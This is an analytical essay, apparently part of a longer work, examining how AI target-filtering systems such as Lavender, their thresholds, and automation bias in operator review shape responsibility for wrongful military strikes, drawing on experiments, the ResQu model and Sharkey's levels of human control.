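One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B., said that his superiors shouted for more targets. On days when too few people had scores high enough to authorise an attack, the officers attacked at a lower threshold. The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and B. said the number changed constantly depending on where they set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When it was low, the system's output began to include police and civil defence workers, who in his view helped the Hamas government but did not endanger soldiers.

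B. speaks of the threshold and the definition of an operative as if they were the same thing, and in practice they nearly are. A lower threshold admits people who resemble the training examples less closely, so the class widens although its name stays the same. In his account, police and civil defence workers appeared in large numbers when officers lowered the threshold, which suggests that many of them scored below the militants. A higher threshold would have kept those people out, but it would not have protected a rescue worker whose calls closely matched those of a mislabelled example.

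About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that Lavender had been right in 90% of cases, and the army then approved general use of its lists. Officers no longer had to examine why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

By that measure Lavender was far more accurate than the invented filter, where only 45% of the strict list are lawful targets. But a 10% error rate across 37,000 people is 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, the true error rate could be between about 7% and 13% by chance alone, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

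The sample also tested the system at one setting. If officers lowered the threshold afterwards, the 90% no longer applied, and accuracy was probably lower because the additional people had lower scores. The 90% also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes it in one place as accuracy in identifying people who belonged to Hamas, but elsewhere says the other 10% were not in its armed wing. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, so if the checkers accepted any tie to Hamas, they would have counted a police officer as a correct identification, and the sample could not have revealed the problem with the labels.

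For junior suspects, B. said, the only remaining check was whether the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. This check catches a phone that has passed to a militant's wife but not one that has passed to his son or brother, and B. said the latter cases made up most of Lavender's errors. The operator therefore approved close to 100% of the men whom the system wrongly marked, and the filter's error rate became the error rate of the whole process.

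The Washington Post's sources described more variation, saying that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the military reduced this to one when the war began. At times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, and some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked without any confirmation. The two accounts may describe different units or weeks.

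The length of the list helps explain the difference. One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 185,000 hours at five hours each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre. Even if they had done nothing else, a five-hour review of every name would have taken each soldier more than fifty 12-hour days.

### The military's denial, and the evidence since

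The IDF rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, which covered the same testimony, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said this was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that the military does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer statement, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF still maintains that only analysts identify targets, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each one, that a commander decides on the strike, and that neither Lavender nor Habsora may be the sole basis for a target.

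The denial and the testimony can both be accurate if officers ignored the rules or superiors suspended them for junior targets, because much of the denial is about rules and much of the testimony is about practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), as summarised by Nadibaidze and colleagues, suggests a similar explanation. The military may have intended Lavender as a repository for viewing persons of interest, and then used it in this war to validate targets.

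The two sides contradict each other on one point, whether the military predicts who belongs to an armed group, and the evidence there favours the critics. Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021, and that it rated people by their suspected likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Three people familiar with the systems separately described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that the military makes no such predictions, unless it had stopped by the time of the war.

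The IDF itself says that Habsora suggests objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation" for analysts to examine, which makes it a target-filtering system whatever happens afterwards. The IDF also says that the tools rely on intelligence that analysts have already "assessed, and categorized". Those analysts supplied labels, so a biased category would be a problem even if every analyst followed the procedure.

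The number of people who died because of Lavender's errors is unknown. Human Rights Watch could not document when the military used the tools or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says more generally that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. In 2026 the documentary *Naza* presented more testimony from soldiers, but Abraham co-directed it, so it is not an independent check on his article.

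### Who set the threshold

According to the reports that Human Rights Watch relies on, Israeli military officers set the threshold. B.'s account agrees, since he says "we" attacked at a lower one. Neither source gives the name or rank of the person who chose the number. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that the choice had such large effects because everyone in Gaza had a score, so lowering the threshold turned more people into targets without any new intelligence about them.

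These officers were designers in the sense that they chose a setting, but they belong with the commanders and staff who configure the system. They knew the war they were fighting, they were in the chain of command, and the laws of war applied directly to their decisions. If the testimony is right, the analysts who used to examine each suspect lost that judgement, and much of it went to the officers who decided what score was high enough. The engineers had influence through their choice of training examples, which helped determine what sort of people would appear when someone lowered the threshold. If the IDF's account is right, analysts never gave up this judgement, and no threshold marked anyone for attack.

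The officers knew from the sample to expect about one error in ten, and Abraham's sources say that the army treated errors statistically. They could predict roughly how many people on the list would be wrongly marked, but they could not know which ones without the examination they had dropped.

The military could have changed the rate of wrongful approvals because it controlled both the filter and the review. According to the Post, it cut the required confirmation from two pieces of intelligence to one. According to Abraham, officers lowered the filter's threshold when targets ran short. If each change had doubled the error rate at its stage, wrongful approvals would have quadrupled.

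## Operator review: which errors it can correct and how often it does

The numerical example used assumed approval rates of 20% and 5% for items that the filter wrongly lists, and B.'s account implies a rate near 100% for wrongly marked men. Nobody has published this rate for a military that uses such a system, but experimenters have tested how people respond when a machine gives them wrong advice. In some experiments people mostly ignored the bad advice, and in others they followed it more than half the time.

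### What an operator needs

To correct the filter, an operator needs time, information from outside the system, authority to reject an item, and no penalty for rejecting it.

In the earlier example of the truck beside the farm building, the analyst has the drone video, the label "military truck" and a record that lists the building as a weapons store. A closer look at the video may show that the model mislabelled the truck, but it won't show who drives the truck or whether anyone still keeps weapons in the building. To find that out, the analyst needs information the system did not supply, such as a report from a nearby unit or a recent, unlabelled photograph.

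Waiting for that information may take hours, even if the analyst's own work takes minutes. At the other extreme, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft there, killing three people. The operators had the authority to stop the missiles, but their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they had too little training, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

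An analyst has authority if rejecting an item removes it from the list and keeps it off when the software next updates. An analyst who can only add a comment lacks this authority. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) discusses a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator has a duty but too little power over the process to carry it out. The analyst who noted the changes at Minab in 2019 was in roughly this position.

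Penalties for rejecting are often informal. If a rejection needs a written explanation and an approval needs one click, rejecting takes the analyst longer. Superiors who shout for more targets, as B. said his did, discourage rejection further.

Pressure can also improve a review, depending on what people are accountable for. Cummings reports an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which subjects in a flight simulation had to justify their strategies and results. They followed fewer wrong instructions, missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag, and did better overall. By contrast, an analyst who is accountable for the length of the target list has a reason to approve targets.

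Operators who have the final decision can also get it wrong. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this. Cummings puts more of the blame on the display, which did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing. The crew had to work that out themselves, and they believed the climbing airliner was descending towards them.

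### Errors that stay hidden

If an operator has everything on the list above, they can correct wrongly listed items. For example, they can find out that the truck belongs to a farmer and reject it. They still cannot correct the omissions described earlier.

Even a thorough review can miss an error in the definition of a class. Suppose the designers have put civil defence workers in the class "militant", as Abraham's source said of Lavender's training data. The operator investigates one man and establishes beyond doubt that he drives an ambulance for the civil defence service. This confirms the label under the system's definition, so better information makes the operator more certain of the wrong answer unless the operator also compares the class with the law. Even then, removing this man from the list leaves hundreds of others on it for the same reason, and only someone who can change the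 class can remove them together.

Other errors appear only in the list as a whole. If 30 of 40 listed trucks come from one district, the enemy may keep most of its trucks there, or the drones may have spent most of their time there. An operator can't tell which by examining any single truck. Someone would have to compare the list with the flight records, and that is rarely the job of a person who approves items one at a time.

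Operator review also can't correct errors that arise after it. If a driver's family climbs into the truck ten minutes after the operator correctly approved the strike, only the people who fire the weapon can see that the judgement no longer holds.

The claim that operator review is sufficient should therefore be stated more narrowly than its defenders usually state it. Good review can catch wrongly listed items, but even with more staff and time, operators won't catch every error the settings cause.

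### Advice about missiles

An early experiment with a weapons interface involved the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, someone has to choose which of the missiles already in the air to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave this task to 64 undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who worked on paper after about an hour and a half of training. Six other students had failed the qualifying quiz.

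Each student did two scenarios. One came with a table of missiles and targets. The other had the same kind of table plus circles that ranked the candidate missiles by how well they suited the new target. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm couldn't take into account intelligence that they had received.

The ranking made students significantly faster but did not significantly change their overall accuracy (p = .222). However, students given a wrong ranking chose the right missile less often than students given a correct one (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. They left recommendations out of the next prototype.

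The result is weaker than it sounds. Students with a wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so they may have faced a harder problem whatever the circles showed. The advice was about which missile to use, not whether the target was lawful. The students also circled a missile themselves, which takes more thought than approving one the computer has picked.

To separate the effect of bad advice from that of a hard problem, researchers need a comparison group that faces the same problem without advice. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder that made this comparison with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than those without it when the advice was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. The wrong advice itself therefore harmed the performance of trained professionals, although their task did not involve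 weapons.

Having other work to do may make this worse. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Cummings describes, subjects watched a set of gauges while performing a tracking task. Of the 40 subjects, 39 followed incorrect automated instructions, even though other indications contradicted the instructions and the subjects could have checked. An analyst with a long list and several screens is arguably more like these subjects than like a student with one sheet of paper.

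A more accurate filter can also weaken the operator's review. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 survey of the research, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That makes sense, since someone who has seen 200 correct items in a row has little reason to examine the next one. A stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong items on the list, but it may therefore raise the share of those wrong items that the operator approves.

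### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a machine's advice about lethal force. Participants played a drone operator. They saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its own opinion, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

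Participants didn't know that the robot's opinion was random. The robot did tell them it could make mistakes, and the researchers reminded them that errors in the simulation could kill children.

The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and the 423 online participants in the second did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

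The robot's human features mattered little. In the second experiment, participants reversed their answer in 65.1% of disagreements even when the robot was a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. That display is closer to a label on a targeting screen than a talking robot is.

These participants could not check their answers, though, because the symbol was gone and they had only a memory of seeing it for less than a second. People who kept their answer had been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49). In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing their minds would have been sensible if that were true, but they were wrong to believe it, because the robot had never shown them a correct result.

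Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military procedure, and they call for studies with soldiers and police. They also found that participants were less willing to abandon an initial judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". The overall percentages therefore probably overstate how often the robot persuaded participants to fire at people they had first judged to be civilians, the error that matters most for wrongful approvals.

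### Civilians and cadets with aircraft

In a larger experiment, participants could partly check the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. After answering, they usually received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

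People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Switching can correct an error if the participant's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Participants also did little better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 (53%) when guessing would have given 50%. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an analyst who can do the job would respond.

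Kahn and colleagues repeated the earlier survey in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the comparison group. To find actual errors, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

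When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. This is the best result here for the sufficiency claim, because future officers who had a few seconds and a way to check rarely switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

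The paper's headline figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%. They are shares of all the rounds examined, including rounds in which the advice was right. These rounds also seem to include some in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes them as rounds where the advice contradicted it. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of all their rounds, which suggests roughly 519 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues analyse almost the same number, 516.

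If so, a participant who was right, got correct advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. That could explain the paper's high rejection rates (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians), and it would make them poor evidence that people distrust algorithms. The 8.3% figure would also slightly understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because a cadet who had already chosen the wrong answer could not be persuaded to switch to it. If cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed about 11% of their correct answers. The same rough calculation gives 35% for civilians, so cadets still resisted wrong advice much better.

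The researchers told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the supposedly well-tested adviser, while the comparable civilians made almost no distinction. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. But operators usually get such descriptions from developers or commanders, so a careful operator may rely on a bad system because someone else has vouched for it. The 90% accuracy that Israeli intelligence staff reported for Lavender would have had this effect on anyone who took it at face value.

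The cadets also followed an AI algorithm only slightly more often than a human analyst, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary deference commanders have always shown to advice from their scouts and staff. This supports the second step of the argument for the sufficiency claim. The comparison is limited, however, because an analyst's mistaken idea about trucks affects only that analyst's reports, while the same error in a model affects its assessment of every truck the drones film.

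The cadets were volunteers who answered a survey that took about 12 minutes. They were not at war, and no superior was asking them for more targets. They are also students, and mid-career officers may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues point out that the survey could not measure what people miss when the machine gives no alert. They add that if staff follow standing procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior commanders' decisions, not an individual operator's bias.

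People may also resist some kinds of advice more than others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but this comes from their written explanations, and people who defer to a machine may well describe the decision as their own. The advice was also moral, and an operator who distrusts a computer's ethical judgment may still accept its identification of an object as a truck.

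The experiments suggest that people correct a machine far more often when they can do the task themselves and can check the answer, but they don't prove it, because the cadets and the participants in the robot study did different tasks. In the aircraft survey, participants switched after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, although most were close to guessing even in the practice rounds.

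The aircraft and robot experiments also had participants give their own answer before they heard the machine's, which probably makes people look more independent than operators are. Operators using a target-filtering system see the machine's answer first, because an item's presence on the list is already a recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, a technique that reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants had already given an answer, and most still deferred to the machine. To apply the technique to a filtered list, the military would have to mix in items that the system had not marked and hide which ones it had. Doing so would lengthen the list, which the system is meant to shorten.

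### How much the operator adds

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure the operator's contribution. Their responsibility quantification (ResQu) model is based on how uncertain someone who knows the machine's output would still be about what happens next. If no uncertainty is left, the operator has added nothing to the outcome.

The model measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy, written H. For an event with several possible results, each with probability p:

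H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when the result is certain and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. For a system in which a machine classifies objects and a person decides, the operator's share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification, Z is whether an attack on the object follows, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. The score is 0 if the classification fully determines whether an attack follows, and 1 if the outcome doesn't depend on the classification.

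In a hypothetical case, a system searches 100 objects and lists 20. The operator approves 15 of them, and nobody attacks an unlisted object. Any given object has a 15% chance of being attacked, so H(Z) is 0.61. Once the list is known, there is no uncertainty about the 80 unlisted objects, while each of the 20 listed objects has a 75% chance of being attacked, which gives an entropy of 0.81. Averaged over all 100 objects, the remaining uncertainty is 0.20 × 0.81, or 0.16. The operator's share is 0.16 / 0.61, or about 0.27.

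Small changes to the case show what the score does and doesn't measure.

| Case | Objects searched | Listed | Approved | Operator's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator rejects a quarter of the list | 100 | 20 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Operator approves everything | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Operator tosses a coin for each item | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Operator rejects a quarter of the list, but the system searches more | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 0.14 |

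The operator who tosses a coin gets the highest score because the formula measures how much a person changes the outcome, not whether the changes are right. An operator who approves all 20 items scores 0, whether they never looked at the screen or spent an hour on each item and found every one lawful. The operator in the last row handles the same list in the same way as the operator in the first, but the score falls by almost half because the software discarded more objects beforehand. If most of those objects were goats and sheds, it's hard to see why the operator should count as less responsible.

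Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits of their model. It assumes that the system behaves the same way over time and that the characteristics of both human and machine are fully known, and it ignores the timing of decisions. These assumptions fail in war whenever officers change a threshold or the enemy changes its habits. Their worked example also assumes that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of an object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signals. An analyst who looks at the same video as the machine has much less to contribute.

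A follow-up by Douer and Meyer, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), calculated people's share of responsibility from their observed behaviour to test whether the theory could predict it. Another application of the model, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), is by its own description a proof of concept. Nobody appears to have published a ResQu score for a targeting system in use.

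Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and they call broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. Their conclusion fits the fourth step of the relocation claim, that attacks depend mainly on the settings. It doesn't establish the fifth, that the designers exercise the judgement, because the formula compares the operator with the machine's output and leaves out the designers. The score could be just as low if the output surprised everyone who helped choose the settings.

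### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran and, based on officials' totals, a little over 300 a day after the first four days. Dividing the time by the number of targets doesn't show how long operators spent reviewing each one, though the first day's average of about one target every 86 seconds sounds like the rubber-stamping that critics fear.

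That figure would be the review time only if one person reviewed the targets one after another, started when the bombing did, and rejected none. At 330 targets a day, five reviewers each working eight hours would have about 7 minutes per target, and fifty would have about 73 minutes. If they rejected half the items, they would have to review twice as many, and the times would fall to under 4 and about 36 minutes. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of rejections is public.

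Centcom also reviewed targets before the war began. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 25 people one 40-hour week. A military preparing for war can spare that many people, so the pace of the opening strikes doesn't show that the review was hasty. A long preparation doesn't show that the review was careful either, since people had years to correct the record at Minab and didn't. When a mobile launcher appears in the middle of the campaign, it may move again before reviewers have spent as much time on it as staffing would allow.

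The totals are also hard to interpret as counts of decisions. A compound with several buildings may be counted as one target or several, and one review may cover the whole compound. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may also each spend time on a single target.

Maven saved hours in preparing target lists, but the published totals don't show how commanders divided those hours between closer review and more targets.

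A rejection rate would help, but a low one would be ambiguous, because operators reject few items both when the filter is excellent and when they aren't paying attention. A better test would be to slip items known to be wrong into the list during an exercise, at the pace and with the staff of a real campaign, and count how many the operators catch.

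## Sharkey's five levels of human control applied to a filtered list

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has used research on automation bias to argue that some forms of operator review are too weak for any weapon. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. His short paper *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (April 2018) sorts human control into five levels. He wrote it for the states discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, but levels 2 and 3 also fit decision-support systems.

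| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses what to attack from a program's list of targets | Acceptable if the person deliberates |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on the program's target | Unacceptable |
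| 5 | Plays no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because people come to trust the computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Level 4 makes this worse by adding a deadline, and the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. He says this default undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. At level 5, the weapon is autonomous.

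At level 2, the person has to consider whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, and whether the suggested targets are lawful. An earlier version of the scale, in Sharkey and Brehm's *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), is stricter on this point. It requires a person who can judge whether "all (or indeed any)" of the suggested targets are permissible. An operator whose superiors expect ten targets from every list has little freedom to conclude that none is permissible.

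Sharkey ends with five necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Whoever commands the attack or operates the weapon should:

1. have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, including whether the target is still legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
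4. have enough time to deliberate about the nature of the targets, whether attacking them is necessary and appropriate, and what harm the attack might do incidentally or by accident;
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These conditions closely match his description of level 1. If an operator at level 2 meets all five, the main difference from level 1 is that a program drew up the list.

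### Fast and slow reasoning

Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between fast, automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, and slow, deliberative reasoning, which they use to make diplomatic decisions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls these System 1 and System 2. Fast reasoning starts first. A person can override it, but doing so takes attention and memory, so stress or a demand for a quick decision easily disrupts the override.

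Sharkey lists four weaknesses of fast reasoning, and an analyst looking at the truck beside the farm building could show any of them. Fast reasoning suppresses doubt, so the analyst may treat a truck that might be military as definitely military. It invents causes and intentions, as when an observer in Sharkey's example sees people loading rakes onto a truck and concludes that they are loading rifles. It favours whatever someone has suggested, such as the label "military truck". It also makes a convincing story out of the available evidence and ignores missing evidence.

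Kahneman calls the last weakness "What You See Is All There Is". Sharkey illustrates it with a man firing a rifle, who seems hostile until a quick look around shows he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

Anyone who looks around can see the wolf, but an operator with a cropped picture of the man can't look around. Slow reasoning still helps, because a careful operator will notice that the picture doesn't show what the man is aiming at and can ask for a wider view. It helps much less with objects the filter has left out, because the operator can't tell from a list what is missing from it.

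### Where a filtered list belongs on the scale

An operator who chooses from a list is at level 2, and an operator who approves one proposed target is at level 3. The same software can produce either arrangement.

Suppose a system has marked 40 trucks. If it shows them all on a map and lets the analyst open any of them, compare them and nominate some or none, the analyst is at level 2. If it shows one truck at a time with buttons to approve or reject it, the analyst is at level 3. If it forwards each truck to the firing unit as a target unless the analyst objects within 30 seconds, and the unit fires without another check, the analyst is at level 4. Whoever designs the screen and the procedure can therefore move the analyst from level 2 to level 4 without changing the data sources, the classes or the threshold.

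A shortage of time can have the same effect even if the screen stays the same. If the analyst has two hours and needs 12 minutes to deliberate about each truck, there is time for only ten of the 40. Deciding on all 40 would leave three minutes for each, and the analyst would end up quickly approving targets from a list that was meant to support a choice.

Sharkey considers a ranked list "particularly problematic" because people tend to accept the top target unless they have the time and attention to think. Ranking also affects which targets the analyst considers. An analyst who starts at the top of the list of 40 trucks will have reached only the tenth when the two hours are up. The ranking then acts as a second threshold, excluding the other 30 trucks as if they had scored too low to appear. If the commander needs ten targets and the analyst approves the first ten in order, the analyst is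 approving targets the program selected, which is level 3 control, even though the screen allows a level 2 choice from a list.

Removing the rank numbers doesn't solve this, because every list has an order. Sorting by score still ranks the trucks, and sorting by time of detection favours whatever the drones filmed last. A random order would stop the software from steering the analyst to particular trucks, but it might put a launcher that is about to move in thirty-fifth place. Ranking therefore has a military use, and Sharkey doesn't rule it out if the operator has enough time.

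His warning makes it harder to decide whether to display scores. Showing them lets the analyst tell strong matches from weak ones, but it also ranks the list. A designer could show the score only after the analyst has recorded a judgement, but the analyst would already know that any item on the list had scored above the threshold.

Sharkey's evidence against level 3, where a person approves a single proposed target, fits ranked lists better. He cites Cummings's Tomahawk research. If he means the experiment with 64 students, they saw several ranked missiles and picked one themselves, which supports his concern about ranking at level 2 at least as much as his rejection of level 3.

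Level 2 also has an advantage over level 3 because it lets the operator compare targets. Sharkey and Brehm say that the person should select the target whose attack is likely to cause the least civilian harm. An operator who sees one truck at a time can judge whether attacking it would be excessive, but not whether attacking the next one would have been likely to harm fewer civilians.

The level may be in dispute even for a widely described system. In B.'s account of Lavender, officers could in principle choose whom to attack from a list, which is level 2, but they spent about 20 seconds on each man and approved nearly everyone the system had marked, which in practice is level 3. In the IDF's account, analysts examine every target independently, which is close to level 1. The two sides disagree about what people did with the output, so a description of the software alone wouldn't be enough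 to determine the level.

### What happens before level 1

All five levels describe what a person does once a target or a list exists, not how it came to exist. Suppose that software reduces 10,000 objects to 179 and an analyst passes one of them, a warehouse, to a commander. The commander spends a day reviewing it with a live drone feed, a lawyer and the power to call off the strike. This meets Sharkey's description of level 1, yet the software's settings determined that the commander would spend the day on this warehouse and never hear of the 9,821 discarded objects.

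Whether such a case counts as level 1 depends on the version of the scale. In 2014, Sharkey and Brehm wrote that the person at level 1 "engages with and selects" the target. It is doubtful that the warehouse case meets that description, because a program did much of the selecting. The 2018 guidelines require only that the person deliberate about the target, and the commander has done so. Sharkey doesn't explain the change there and may have considered it stylistic, but it determines whether level 1, the ideal level, rules out the use of a filter.

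The guidelines do not discuss who chooses the data sources, classes or thresholds, so the claim that the scale leaves a gap here is an inference. Sharkey doesn't object to computers helping with targeting. In the summary of his longer treatment, *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016), he proposes a balance between the best of human abilities and the best of what computers can do. A filter that searches footage nobody has time to watch could be part of that balance. He also says there that his classification makes command and control, and the allocation of responsibility, more transparent.

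Sharkey's levels describe human control over the last step. If a system operates at level 2, an outsider knows that a person makes the final choice from a list. In the earlier invented example, the system would be at level 2 with either threshold, although the strict one produced a list of 179 items and the loose one a list of 590, with much more civilian property on it. For an outsider who wants to know who is responsible for a wrongful attack, the difference between the two thresholds may matter as much as the difference between levels 2 and 3.

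A prior selection doesn't in itself deprive the commander of control. Commanders have always relied on scouts and maps, as noted in the sufficiency claim, so if this gap disqualified a filtered list, it would disqualify all targeting. But the prior selection can still limit what careful deliberation achieves, even in protecting civilians.

For instance, suppose the enemy has two ammunition depots of equal military value. One is beside a village and scores 0.86. The other is camouflaged in open country and scores 0.78. With a threshold of 0.80, the operator sees only the depot beside the village. The operator may deliberate for hours, correctly judge that the depot is a lawful target and that the expected harm isn't excessive, and approve the attack. Attacking the other depot would have been safer, but the operator can't meet Sharkey and Brehm's requirement to choose the least harmful target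 if that target isn't on the list. An omission can therefore endanger civilians near enemy targets as well as the operator's own side.

### Whether the five conditions close the gap

Sharkey's conditions require more of the operator than the levels do. An operator with full awareness of the area around the school at Minab would have seen the painted walls and play areas, regardless of the database entry. An operator who met the first condition could therefore catch items wrongly listed because of almost any error in the data sources or the threshold.

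The second condition would have helped less at Minab. It covers changes since the attack was planned, and the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017. An operator who checked only for recent changes could truthfully have reported none.

The fourth condition helps when a class is badly defined, such as a "militant" class that includes civil defence workers. An operator who asks only whether an ambulance driver fits that class will approve the attack. Sharkey requires the operator to deliberate about the nature of the target and whether attacking it is appropriate. The operator therefore has to ask what the class was meant to represent, and should then reject the attack on the driver.

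If "full" awareness is read literally, the requirement closes the gap for wrongful attacks but also rules out much ordinary warfare. A commander who orders artillery fire on a position that a patrol reported an hour ago doesn't have full awareness of the target area, with or without software. Few armed forces would accept a standard that forbids such fire.

If "full" means "enough for a sound judgement", armed forces could meet the condition, but someone has to decide how much is enough. In a targeting cell, the people who choose the feeds and screen layout largely make that decision. The operator may feel fully informed because the map, the image and the label agree, even if all three come from the same old record. Kahneman calls this "What You See Is All There Is", and here the designers determine what the operator sees. To prevent it, the condition would need to require that some of the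 operator's information come from outside the filter's sources. Sharkey doesn't say this, but it is consistent with his advice to look around.

No reading of the conditions covers omissions from the list. Awareness of "the target area" concerns the surroundings of one attack, not the depot in open country or a district that the drones never visited. Every strike in a campaign could meet all five conditions even if the drones' flight plans shaped the campaign as a whole.

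The fifth condition has a similar limit. An operator who finds that the building on the screen is a clinic can abort the attack. If it is the third clinic that week, the sensible response is to suspend the target class or database that keeps putting clinics on the list, but the condition covers only the individual attack.

Sharkey's conditions therefore give the sufficiency claim a demanding standard for approving individual attacks. An operator who meets them exercises real judgement over each attack, and the relocation claim is wrong about that operator. But meeting the conditions doesn't show that anyone exercises judgement over which targets the system puts forward.

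### Levels that vary with the weapon and its use

Some existing weapons would fail on Sharkey's scale, although few people object to them. The American Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles or shells within seconds. Sharkey and Brehm acknowledge that operators of such systems can do little more than switch them on and off, and that by 2014 armed forces had used them only where few things could interfere with the sensors and no civilians were present.

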